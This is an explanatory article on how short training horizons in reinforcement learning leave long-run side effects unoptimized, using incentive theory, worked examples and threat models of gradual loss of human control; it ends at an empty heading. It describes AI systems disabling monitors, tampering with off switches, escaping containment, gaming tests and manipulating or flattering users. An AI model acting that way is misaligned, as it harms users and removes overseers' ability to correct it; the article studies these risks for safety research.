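# Long-run side effects of AI systems trained on short horizons

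## What a training horizon is and what question it raises

The training horizon of an AI system is how long after an action its consequences can still affect the signal that trains the system. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach robots to walk and programs to play games, and to finish training chatbots, where the reward often represents how much people like a reply. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose what to do in each situation.

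A policy's actions continue to affect the world after its training horizon ends. Most of these later effects are surely trivial. But some AI systems talk to very large numbers of people every day, and researchers disagree about whether the later effects add up, and whether they could add up enough to weaken people's control over their own institutions.

### Counting later rewards

A chess move that gives away a piece looks bad at once and may win the game twenty moves later. Anyone who trains a chess program has to decide how much the later win counts. The usual device is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), which multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Let r₀ be the reward that follows an action immediately, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

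G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward k steps ahead therefore has the weight γᵏ. The weights fall off quickly unless γ is very close to 1:

| Discount factor | 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| γ = 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| γ = 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The top row is myopic training, in which only the immediate reward of each action counts. The other rows have no definite cutoff. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and engineers often use that sum as a rough length for the horizon. A designer can set a definite cutoff by counting only the next few steps.

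Changing γ can change which action is best, and raising it further can reverse that change. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small decision problem in which the best choice changes twice as γ rises from 0 to 1. As a made-up example, suppose one option gives an immediate reward of 10, while another gives a reward of 30 after one step and a penalty of 25 after five steps. The second option is worth about 6 at γ = 0.2, about 17 at γ = 0.7, and 5 at γ = 1. Of these three values, only γ = 0.7 makes the second option better, because the gain still has substantial weight but the later penalty has little.

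A step has no fixed length in real time. It can be a fragment of a word, a whole reply or a day of running a warehouse. Developers tend to divide training into episodes, such as one game or one conversation, and a reward in one episode normally doesn't count toward the value of actions in another. A chatbot trained on separate conversations therefore has a horizon of at most one conversation, even with γ = 1.

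The horizon has been shorter than that for many chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that several common training methods treat a complete reply as one action with one reward, so there are no later rewards to discount. It adds that discounting may matter again as models learn to act in many real steps, such as running code and browsing the web. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes the same shift, from early successes that optimized single replies to newer methods that optimize whole dialogues. Horizons are getting longer, but they are still far shorter than a school year or a career.

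### Why developers use short horizons

The main reason for training on short horizons is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which past actions produced an outcome. If a Go program loses after 200 moves, any of those moves could have caused the loss. When a reward arrives right after a move, it is easier to link the reward to that move.

Long horizons can also make training unstable. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) notes that this tends to happen in reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Researchers had therefore come to treat γ as a setting to adjust until training works, although in principle it is part of the task description. Training on a whole conversation means waiting for the other party to answer, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, and then spreading one final reward over thousands of word fragments. The wait is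 much longer for slow effects. If a developer wanted to reward an assistant for what its users can do a year from now, the first data point would take a year to arrive.

Some researchers also thought short horizons were safer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) discuss myopic training as one alternative to their own approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan written mostly at the AI company DeepMind. They reason that a system trained this way has no incentive to carry out long plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. Many of the failures that worried them bring reward only after several steps. Disabling a monitor, for instance, may bring no reward until the system exploits the lack of monitoring, and with γ = 0 that later reward never counts in favor of disabling the monitor.

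Leike and colleagues wrote that myopic systems "might be sufficient for some tasks," meaning tasks in which people can easily tell which action deserves the credit, and might serve as parts of larger training schemes. They also acknowledged drawbacks. In TAMER, one of the methods they describe, a person scores individual actions and the system learns to take the action with the highest expected score. Somebody who can't do a backflip could teach one this way, but they would have to judge whether each movement helps, and the system's performance is limited by how well they can do so. Leike and colleagues also observe that myopic training leaves the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm. That is a heavy responsibility, since the same paper lists delayed effects, such as those of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, among the reasons why people may be unable to evaluate an outcome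 without help.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea for future systems whose plans people may not be able to follow. They are concerned about systems that earn high reward through a chain of steps their designers would reject. For example, a coding system might first write easy tests and then write poor code that passes them. If training judges the tests on their own, the reward for the later code doesn't reinforce writing easy tests. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, where they expect monitoring to catch most such tricks.

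This case for safety has a gap, because shortening the horizon can remove an incentive but can't supply a missing one. The examples of failure that Leike and colleagues give include both kinds of problem. A system may have an incentive to interfere with its off switch, cheat when nobody is watching, break out of containment or create other agents. They also list side effects, where the problem is that nothing rewards the system for reducing effects unrelated to its task.

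### Effects beyond the horizon

Suppose a woman learning Spanish has an AI assistant draft her regular emails to her landlord in Seville. The drafts are quick and correct, and she gives each one a good rating within a minute. Six months later, she hasn't written a Spanish sentence on her own, and her written Spanish is worse than when she started. Her lost skill is an unoptimized effect, meaning one that a policy causes but that training neither rewarded nor penalized, because it came too late or because nobody measured it.

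So consequences beyond the horizon can't affect the training signal, but the policy can still cause them. A short horizon doesn't even confine the policy to short-sighted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one word fragment at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs.

Late effects and unmeasured effects need different remedies, and a longer horizon helps only with late ones. If the ratings cover only the emails, her Spanish is missing from the sum at γ = 0.999 as well as at γ = 0. Lengthening the horizon may even do harm. A woman who can no longer write Spanish comes back for more drafts, and with a long enough horizon, her later good ratings count in favor of the replies that made her dependent. The assistant would then have a control incentive over her skill, meaning that it could get higher reward by changing that skill. Formal work on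 incentives distinguishes this case from one where a policy merely affects her skill.

The example is invented, but effects of this kind are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumors unaided within three months of getting AI support. A comparison over time can't by itself rule out other causes, and one study of one skill is weak evidence about AI in general. According to the same review, little research follows people long enough to show cumulative effects on their autonomy.

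### The comparison with pollution

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. The textbook case is a factory that empties its waste into a river and pays nothing for the damage downstream. The owner may have no wish to pollute the river, but the damage doesn't appear in the factory's accounts, so the owner decides how much to produce without considering it.

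A reward that stops at the end of a conversation leaves out later harm, much as a factory's accounts leave out the harm it does to others. In both cases the damage can grow with the amount of activity, and the obvious remedy is to count it, through a tax on the factory or a penalty in the reward. The comparison also applies to the companies that build these systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists market failure among the obstacles to managing AI risks, because firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, all of which describe the decline of one customer's Spanish.

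The comparison is wrong in a few ways, though. Clean production usually costs more, so competition puts steady pressure on a factory to pollute. Training generally puts no such pressure on a policy to produce harmful unoptimized effects, since the reward is the same with or without them. The pressure exists only where the behavior that earns the reward also produces the effect, as when a draft is so complete that it leaves the user nothing to practice. Anyone who claims that a particular effect arises this way has to show it for that case.

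The person harmed is often in a different position too. The farmer downstream never agreed to the factory, but the woman with the landlord chose the assistant, benefits from it and supplied the ratings. Her loss seems more like neglecting her own future than like pollution. It becomes an ordinary externality when other people depend on the skill, as patients depend on a doctor's skill.

The developer may also track results that appear after the training horizon. A company that retrains its assistant every few months can look at complaints, cancellations and subscriptions before it decides which version to keep. This is an outer loop, a slower process that selects among policies by their later results. It may catch a harmful effect that training missed. But if customers who lose a skill also keep paying, it may just as easily select for the harm, and calling the harm an accidental by-product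 would then be misleading.

### From side effects to lost control

Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in people's ability to steer their institutions and correct AI systems, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to run. Both reasons weaken as AI replaces human work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes passive loss of control, in which reliance on AI undermines human control, from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is a matter of degree and that people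 can lose it without any AI gaining it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios, which it says rest on a shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence slowly declines.

Kulveit and colleagues see competition as the driving force, because firms and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Competition would have this effect whatever the AI systems' training horizon. Unoptimized effects could be a main route to the same loss of human control, contribute a little to it, or hardly matter.

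The argument from one woman's rusty Spanish to a society that has lost control of its affairs depends on four claims, and each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. Such effects exist. Taken loosely this is trivial, since every action has later consequences. The claim worth testing is that systems trained on short horizons cause late effects large enough to detect and to trace back to the system.

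2. They add up instead of cancelling. An assistant might leave one user out of practice and teach another a good deal, or do both to the same person in different months. Accumulation needs drift, which is change that keeps the same direction over many interactions.

3. They tend to be harmful. A person who forgets long division after buying a calculator has lost a skill and perhaps nothing that matters. Handing mental work to a machine can also free attention for other things, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

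4. They go uncorrected long enough to cost people control. Users can notice and change their habits, schools can change how they test, and developers can retrain. Against this, the same review concedes that it is hard to distinguish a passing adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. It also calls the idea that individual losses could build up across whole societies highly speculative, and finds that methods for measuring such a build-up are lacking.

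Somebody who gave each claim four chances in five, granted the ones before it, would give all four together about 41%.

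## Formal theory on effects without incentives

Researchers who study incentives in machine learning have precisely defined unoptimized effects, mostly using causal diagrams. Their work shows which effects a shorter training horizon discourages, which it does not, and what else must be true for the remaining effects to be harmless.

### A test for control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a system and its surroundings with a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with nodes for the system's decision, for the reward and for whatever else matters, and with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks:

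posts → opinions → clicks

The posts also affect the clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. The designers are happy for the system to get clicks this way, but not by making the user's opinions more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

The definition of a control incentive separates the two routes. Take an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the highest expected reward possible, and let everything run as it does under that policy, with one exception: some variable X takes the value it would have had if the system had made a different decision, d. Write U for the total reward and U(X_d) for the total reward after this one substitution. The system has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

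E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where E stands for the expected value. In the example, the user still sees the same posts but holds the opinions that other posts would have produced. If that changes the expected number of clicks, then some of the system's reward depends on what it does to opinions.

Checking the definition directly requires exact numbers, which designers seldom have. Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone determines whether any choice of numbers could create a control incentive over X. Some choice can if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the reward, and none can otherwise. The test therefore can't measure how strong an incentive is, and its result is only as accurate as the graph, so whoever draws the graph has to know what causes what.

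A control incentive over X requires both that the decision affects X and that X affects the reward. A user's original opinions affect clicks, but the user formed them before seeing any posts, so the system can't change them. In the opposite case, which includes unoptimized effects, the decision affects X but X does not affect the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition ignores such side effects, so every optimal policy may change X in the same way even though there is no control incentive over X.

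They also show how to turn the first case into the second. Instead of rewarding actual clicks, the designers can reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of what the user liked before seeing the posts. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the system's reward, although the posts can still change them. The redesign works only if the model correctly predicts the original user's clicks, and training it on data from people whose opinions the posts have already changed would make its predictions wrong.

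### What a short horizon cuts

The same test works for effects that are spread over time. For the woman who has an assistant write her emails to Seville, the path is

today's draft → her Spanish next year → her ratings next year

If the training signal includes next year's ratings, the path reaches the reward. With γ = 0, only today's rating counts, so the path stops at her Spanish and the control incentive disappears. The first arrow remains because people still lose a language they don't practice.

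In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this by following the arrows in a causal diagram. A system trained by their short-horizon method has a control incentive over the current state of its surroundings and the current reward, but not over any later state or reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces control incentives over all of them. They note that the system can still gain by misleading whoever scores its current action. They also note that, although this kind of training does not encourage schemes that take several steps, a model may have learned such behavior elsewhere, for instance from training meant to give it a certain character.

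The path to later rewards is fully cut only when the discount factor γ is exactly 0 or the designer sets a definite cutoff. At γ = 0.9, the path to a reward 50 steps ahead is still complete, so the graph allows an incentive that may be far too weak to matter. Deciding whether it matters requires a numerical estimate of its strength.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out the numbers for a simple model of an AI adviser whose reward is the user's approval in each round. The adviser can give the most helpful answer available, or it can send a message that makes the user rely on it more, at a cost of c in immediate approval. Reliance is the share of the user's behavior that follows the advice. From a starting point of zero, one such message raises it by η (eta), and each unit of reliance adds α (alpha) to the approval in every later round. If reliance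 never fades, building it pays only when

γ > c / (αη + c)

Oberman's example has c = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.01, which puts the threshold for γ at about 0.91. If γ is 0.95 and the user's reliance returns to zero after each session, one early message that builds reliance gains about 0.097 in later approval in a 15-round session, slightly less than c. In a 16-round session it gains about 0.102, slightly more than c. The best policy therefore builds reliance only in the longer session. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real assistant, and a real threshold would surely be less sharp, but in the model a small change in the horizon can create an incentive where there was none.

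Oberman also makes clear that the threshold doesn't cover loss of skill. People who stop doing a task get worse at it even if the adviser has no incentive to cause this, and a reset that eliminates reliance does not restore the skill. Sessions of 15 rounds would remove the adviser's incentive to cultivate the woman's dependence, but her Spanish would still get worse.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when it exists but the system behaves as if it didn't. Myopic training is one way to hide an incentive whose reward comes later. In a footnote, they warn that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behavior, which "may still occur incidentally." Having no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't give a system an incentive to preserve them.

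Krueger and colleagues think this is often desirable. People change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a good argument, and a system trained to keep their preferences fixed would have an incentive to prevent that. This is a fair point about deliberate interference in either direction, but it leaves open whether the incidental changes do any harm.

### Why safety depends on stable state

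That question is central to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which focuses on parts of the world it calls "delicate". It is hard to specify a reward for these parts, either because there is no agreed ranking of the possibilities, as with political beliefs, or because the law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading system were rewarded for moving a market price. They are also open to manipulation, so deliberate attempts to change them can easily do damage.

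A part of the world can be open to manipulation and still be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction between accidents and attacks from computer security. A program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their files protects them against accidents but does not stop an attacker.

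They propose rewarding an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part of the world. Training scores each action as if that part had developed as it would have under some default behavior. In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can shove that person into a river. Ordinary training produces an agent that shoves the person and collects 10. Under the new objective, training computes the reward as if the person were still on the path, so shoving earns nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

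The new objective removes the reward for changing the delicate part of the world but doesn't penalize changing it. Farquhar and colleagues say that a policy trained this way may still change that part systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Removing the incentive therefore makes the system safe only where the state is stable. They point out that several earlier proposals, including the plan to reward predicted clicks, assumed this stability without acknowledging it.

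A single harmful example proves that something isn't stable, but proving that it is stable would require ruling out harm from every ordinary way of behaving. This can't be done completely for anything open to manipulation, because some sequence of actions does cause harm and a system might stumble on it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree."

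They think the assumption may be reasonable for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that calculates the reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences. But they give a reason to doubt the second case. If the content that most interests a person, given their existing beliefs, would also radicalize them, a recommender that aims only at interest would repeatedly push them in that direction. They connect this to Armstrong and Gorman's (2021) point that a system may systematically influence something without any incentive to do so if that thing is statistically related to the reward. In a simulation they borrowed from Krueger and colleagues, people's tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

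The puzzle box is a little too reassuring as a picture of trained systems. Someone fumbling at random presses the box from all sides, whereas a trained policy repeats whatever has earned reward, in much the same way for a great many people. If that behavior also puts pressure on a weak spot, the pressure there continues. A skill that needs practice looks unstable in this sense, because every good draft the system writes takes away some of the user's practice.

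Designers could also limit the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests an influence budget, which caps how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and in total over a period. The paper's example of an unintended shift is a recommender that optimizes immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, stimulating content, and may shorten its users' attention spans. A budget would apply even where the system has no control incentive, so it doesn't depend on stability. It does require a way to measure the shift and decide how much is acceptable. For an educational system, designers might compare the shift with the one a human tutor produces, since a tutor is supposed to change the student.

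### Influencing and having an incentive to influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as always being in some cognitive state, written θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The state determines how the person scores the system's actions, and the actions can change the state. The paper then compares two histories, one in which the system follows its policy and one in which it does nothing at every step.

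A policy influences the person if the cognitive state develops differently from how it would have developed with no action by the system. Since chance plays a part, the exact comparison is between probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing)

A training objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy influences them. If some optimal policy doesn't affect how the person develops, influence may still happen, but the objective doesn't require it.

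An incentive to influence is broader than a control incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system whose reward depends only on how random its behavior is, so the optimal policy acts completely at random. If random actions change the person, then every optimal policy changes the person, and their definition counts this as an incentive to influence. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition there is no control incentive, because the person's state has no effect on the reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because many real settings don't seem stable enough for accidental effects to be safe. An effect that the system isn't optimizing for can therefore count as an incentive to influence but never as a control incentive, and the word "incentive" in a paper's conclusions can mean either.

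One weakness of the definition is that it relies on a comparison with doing nothing, but a news feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change which policies count as influencing the reader.

### Three ways the horizon matters

Researchers had given conflicting advice about horizons. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to prevent influence, others gave examples of influence at a horizon of one step, and a talk about YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing three effects of a longer horizon, which can all occur at once.

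A longer horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence. If persuading someone takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes can't complete the process during training, so training can't reinforce it.

It can also make influence more profitable. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man called Bob and a system that can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially gives a score of 10 for being left alone and −100 for conspiracy content. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives such content 100 and its absence −100. Training adds up the scores Bob gives at the time:

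| Steps counted | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

Converting Bob yields less total reward over one or two steps but more over three or more. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, converting him is the better choice when γ is above 0.55. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with only two cognitive states, no chance events and no way back from the second state to the first. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. This is because converting someone lowers reward only once but raises it at every later step.

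Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energized, she scores nudges at 100. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and object less to what happens to Diana. Because the numbers are identical, no formula applied to them alone can distinguish harmful influence from helpful influence. Any claim that long-run effects tend to be harmful therefore requires a judgment from outside the model.

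The third effect favors long horizons, because they can include costs that fall outside short ones. A recommender can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. With a one-step horizon, clickbait is the optimal choice for a reader who is not yet disillusioned. A system that looks further ahead at every step chooses news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

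This remedy works less well when each episode has a fixed end. If training counts rewards only up to the end of a session, the optimal policy in the clickbait example shows news until the last step and then shows clickbait, because the session has no later rewards for clickbait to reduce.

Only one of the two main examples passes the test for a control incentive. Over a long horizon, the system has a control incentive over Bob's outlook because it earns its reward by converting him. At a horizon of one step, the recommender has no control incentive over the reader's trust. It earns its reward from the click, and the loss of trust is a side effect it doesn't optimize for. Both cases count as incentives to influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but shortening the horizon prevents Bob's conversion and causes the reader's loss of trust.

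Influence can also be optimal at intermediate horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In another example from the same paper, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone always gives 1. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A longer horizon may also replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which makes it possible for the system to learn that addicting its users increases its reward. They say it remains an open empirical question whether real recommenders find such strategies.

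Chatbots trained on ratings of single replies are roughly myopic, but Carroll and colleagues argue that even these can influence people in fairly elaborate ways. Such a chatbot can pick up on what a user believes and shape its reply to win approval. The flattery is an optimized effect because it raises the current rating, whereas the user becoming more stubborn over the following year would be an unoptimized one.

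### Retraining can lengthen a horizon

A system with γ = 0 can still behave as if it had a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues show this for greedy recommenders, which pick the item with the highest predicted score, when the score is a long-term result such as total viewing time in a session. By their account, YouTube's recommender worked this way in 2016. The company trains a model to predict the long-term result of each possible recommendation, lets the system act on the predictions, collects new data and retrains the model.

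Suppose a documentary keeps people watching for hours, but only if the system recommends its sequels afterwards. At first the system rarely recommends them, so few long sessions follow the documentary in the data. The model still learns that people who have just finished the documentary watch for a long time if they get a sequel, so the system starts recommending sequels to them. In the next round of data, long sessions follow the documentary, and the system starts recommending the documentary too. Each retraining can credit a later success to a recommendation one step earlier, though no single choice involves any planning.

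Carroll and colleagues prove that this cycle is equivalent to a standard method of long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which one step estimates how well the current policy does and the next improves it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. They note that real systems may fall short of this because long-term results are hard to predict, users and content keep changing, and companies filter and reorder recommendations before users see them. As of 2024, nobody had studied how much these obstacles weaken the effect in practice.

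The retraining cycle is an outer loop, and Krueger and colleagues warn that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that myopic training had hidden. A system's real horizon therefore depends on what its developer measures and how often the developer retrains it. If the developer measures viewing time in a session, the horizon ends with the session. But if the developer measures whether customers still subscribe after a year, selection may act on effects that seem to lie far beyond the horizon.

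### Effects that come too late and effects that nobody counts

An invented example with two actions shows how much a longer horizon can achieve. Action D earns 1 now and lowers every later reward by 0.02. Action C earns 0.9 and has no later effect. D is ahead by 0.1 at once, and the discounted value of the loss it causes is

0.02(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.02γ/(1 − γ)

Training favors D as long as this loss is smaller than 0.1, which is the case when γ is below 5/6, or about 0.83.

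| Discount factor | Later loss, as training counts it | Choice if the loss lowers the system's own reward | Choice if the loss falls on someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | D | D |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | D | D |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | C | D |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | C | D |

A single use of D does little damage, but at γ = 0.8 the comparison favors D every time. After 50 uses, all later rewards are lower by 1.0, so D no longer yields any reward. Fifty uses of D yield a total reward of 25.5, compared with 45 for fifty uses of C.

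At γ = 0.9 the system chooses C, because the training signal gives later losses enough weight. It now has a control incentive over whatever D damages, in this case an incentive to protect it. The graphical test shows only that a path to the reward exists, so a control incentive can be a reason to preserve something or to exploit it. Cutting the path removes both reasons.

If the loss instead falls on a neighbor whose rewards are not part of the training signal, D still earns 1 and C still earns 0.9. Training therefore selects D at every value of γ, including 1.

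An effect can go unoptimized because it comes too late or because the reward never includes it, and a longer horizon fixes only the first problem. Chatbots can have both problems. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for their users' well-being, describes how developers train the models on judgments about which of two responses in a single session is better. Developers rarely measure longer-term results, partly because such results are hard to turn into a frequent training signal.

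Adding the neighbor's losses to the reward isn't always enough, though. If the designer leaves γ at 0.8, the system still chooses D.

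## Formal theory on when side effects add up

Side effects add up only if they tend in one direction instead of cancelling out. Even a small consistent bias can have a larger effect than random variation.

### Drift against noise

Suppose each conversation with an assistant slightly changes how well a person writes Spanish. Let μ (mu) be the average change and σ (sigma) the standard deviation, which measures how much single conversations vary around the average. After n conversations, the expected total change is nμ. If the conversations are independent, the random part of the total is typically about σ√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The drift therefore overtakes the noise after (σ/μ)² conversations. With μ at one hundredth of σ, that takes 10,000:

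| Conversations | Drift, in units of σ | Noise, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who has ten conversations a day would need almost three years to reach 10,000. In a large population, the drift shows up much sooner. If a million people each have 100 conversations with the same assistant, each person's drift is 1σ against noise of 10σ, so none of them could detect it from their own experience. Their average also drifts by 1σ, but its noise is a thousand times smaller, at 0.01σ. A profession's average skill could fall this way without any member noticing.

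Human advisers also have biases, but these vary from person to person. If 1,000 teachers have independent biases that are equally likely to go either way, the average bias across their students is about one thirtieth of a typical teacher's. If one AI model replaces all the teachers, every student gets the same bias, so the average is as large as the model's own. Real cases are less clear-cut, since teachers share textbooks and fashions, and a model doesn't treat all its users alike.

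*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result about systems that pool information from many people. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning about at least one aspect of the world, though it may improve learning about others.

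This arithmetic assumes that effects last. If a share δ (delta) of the accumulated change fades between one conversation and the next, the drift levels off at μ/δ. With μ at σ/100 and δ at 1%, it levels off at 1σ. At that μ, the drift in a single person never exceeds the noise unless δ is below about 0.02%. Averaging over many people still removes the noise, but it doesn't raise the level at which the drift stops, so a drift that is easy to detect in a million people may be too small to matter to any of them.

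### Where a direction could come from

Training pushes the average of a side effect toward a particular value, such as zero, only if the effect influences the reward. A policy that behaves consistently has some average effect on everything it touches, and that average would be exactly zero only by coincidence. The effect could be bad or good. The woman whose assistant writes to her landlord in Seville, for example, might benefit by picking up phrases from its Spanish.

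If a side effect is correlated with the reward, the case Armstrong and Gorman raised, the correlation can determine the sign of the average side effect. Suppose a developer generates 16 drafts for each request and trains the assistant to write like the one with the highest rating. Drafts that leave the user less to do get slightly better ratings, with a correlation of 0.1. If both quantities are normally distributed, the best-rated draft is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in rating, and so about 0.18 standard deviations above the mean in how little it leaves the user to do. So μ is about 0.18σ, and the drift overtakes the noise after about 32 drafts instead of 10,000, even though the correlation accounts for only 1% of the variation in ratings. Dairy breeders had the same problem when they selected cows for milk yield and the cows became less fertile.

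There is some reason to expect a correlation like this in chatbots. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that people's immediate ratings will often reward behavior that saves mental effort, gets a task done faster or makes the user feel more capable. These ratings may be weak evidence of whether the user's abilities are growing or shrinking. The paper doesn't estimate the correlation, which could differ between groups. For example, a student who wants to pass an oral exam may give the best ratings to an assistant that makes them do the talking.

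### When neglected goods share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives the direction of side effects from scarcity. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person. Each attribute has a lowest possible value and uses up part of a limited budget, so the robot can't keep raising all of them. The robot gradually increases the value of its objective and in the long run gets as close to the maximum as the budget allows.

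Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. With invented starting values of 1 for each attribute in the objective and 7 for each of the others, and an even shift of resources from one pair to the other, the formulas give:

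| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's objective | Total for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The person gains at first, because revenue and engagement started with very little of the budget. Past the middle row, each further gain causes a larger loss. A company that evaluated the system early would correctly find that it had made things better.

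Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, so the state wouldn't be final. They note that this may not be a bad outcome, since a person might hardly miss what was lost.

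Another theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, every incomplete objective eventually takes the person below any given level of utility. The condition holds, for instance, when attributes contribute separately to utility and to the budget, and each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the budget it uses. It fails if a unit of diversity and a unit of revenue are always worth the same to the person and always use the same amount of the budget, because the robot can then trade one for the other forever without making the person worse off.

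For side effects, the shared budget matters most. If lowering an omitted attribute frees nothing the robot can use, the robot has no reason to lower it, and the first proof fails. The theorem therefore applies only to things that compete with the reward. The woman's Spanish competes because she can spend an evening either practicing or enjoying a finished email, and she gives a better rating when the email is finished. Her political views don't compete with anything in that exchange, so scarcity is no reason to expect them to change.

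The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes its objective fully. Real training stops at some point, and a system that stops in the middle row of the table leaves the person better off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in its objective is then a gain for the person, but they expect this to be hard because the list of attributes to preserve is long and largely unknown.

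The person can also keep changing the objective. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they take, then revising the objective before conditions change much. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react. In the model, though, the person sees the current state at every revision. Somebody who finds out about a lost skill two years late is revising the objective with old information, so the guarantee doesn't cover effects that take years to appear.

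### Reliance that builds up

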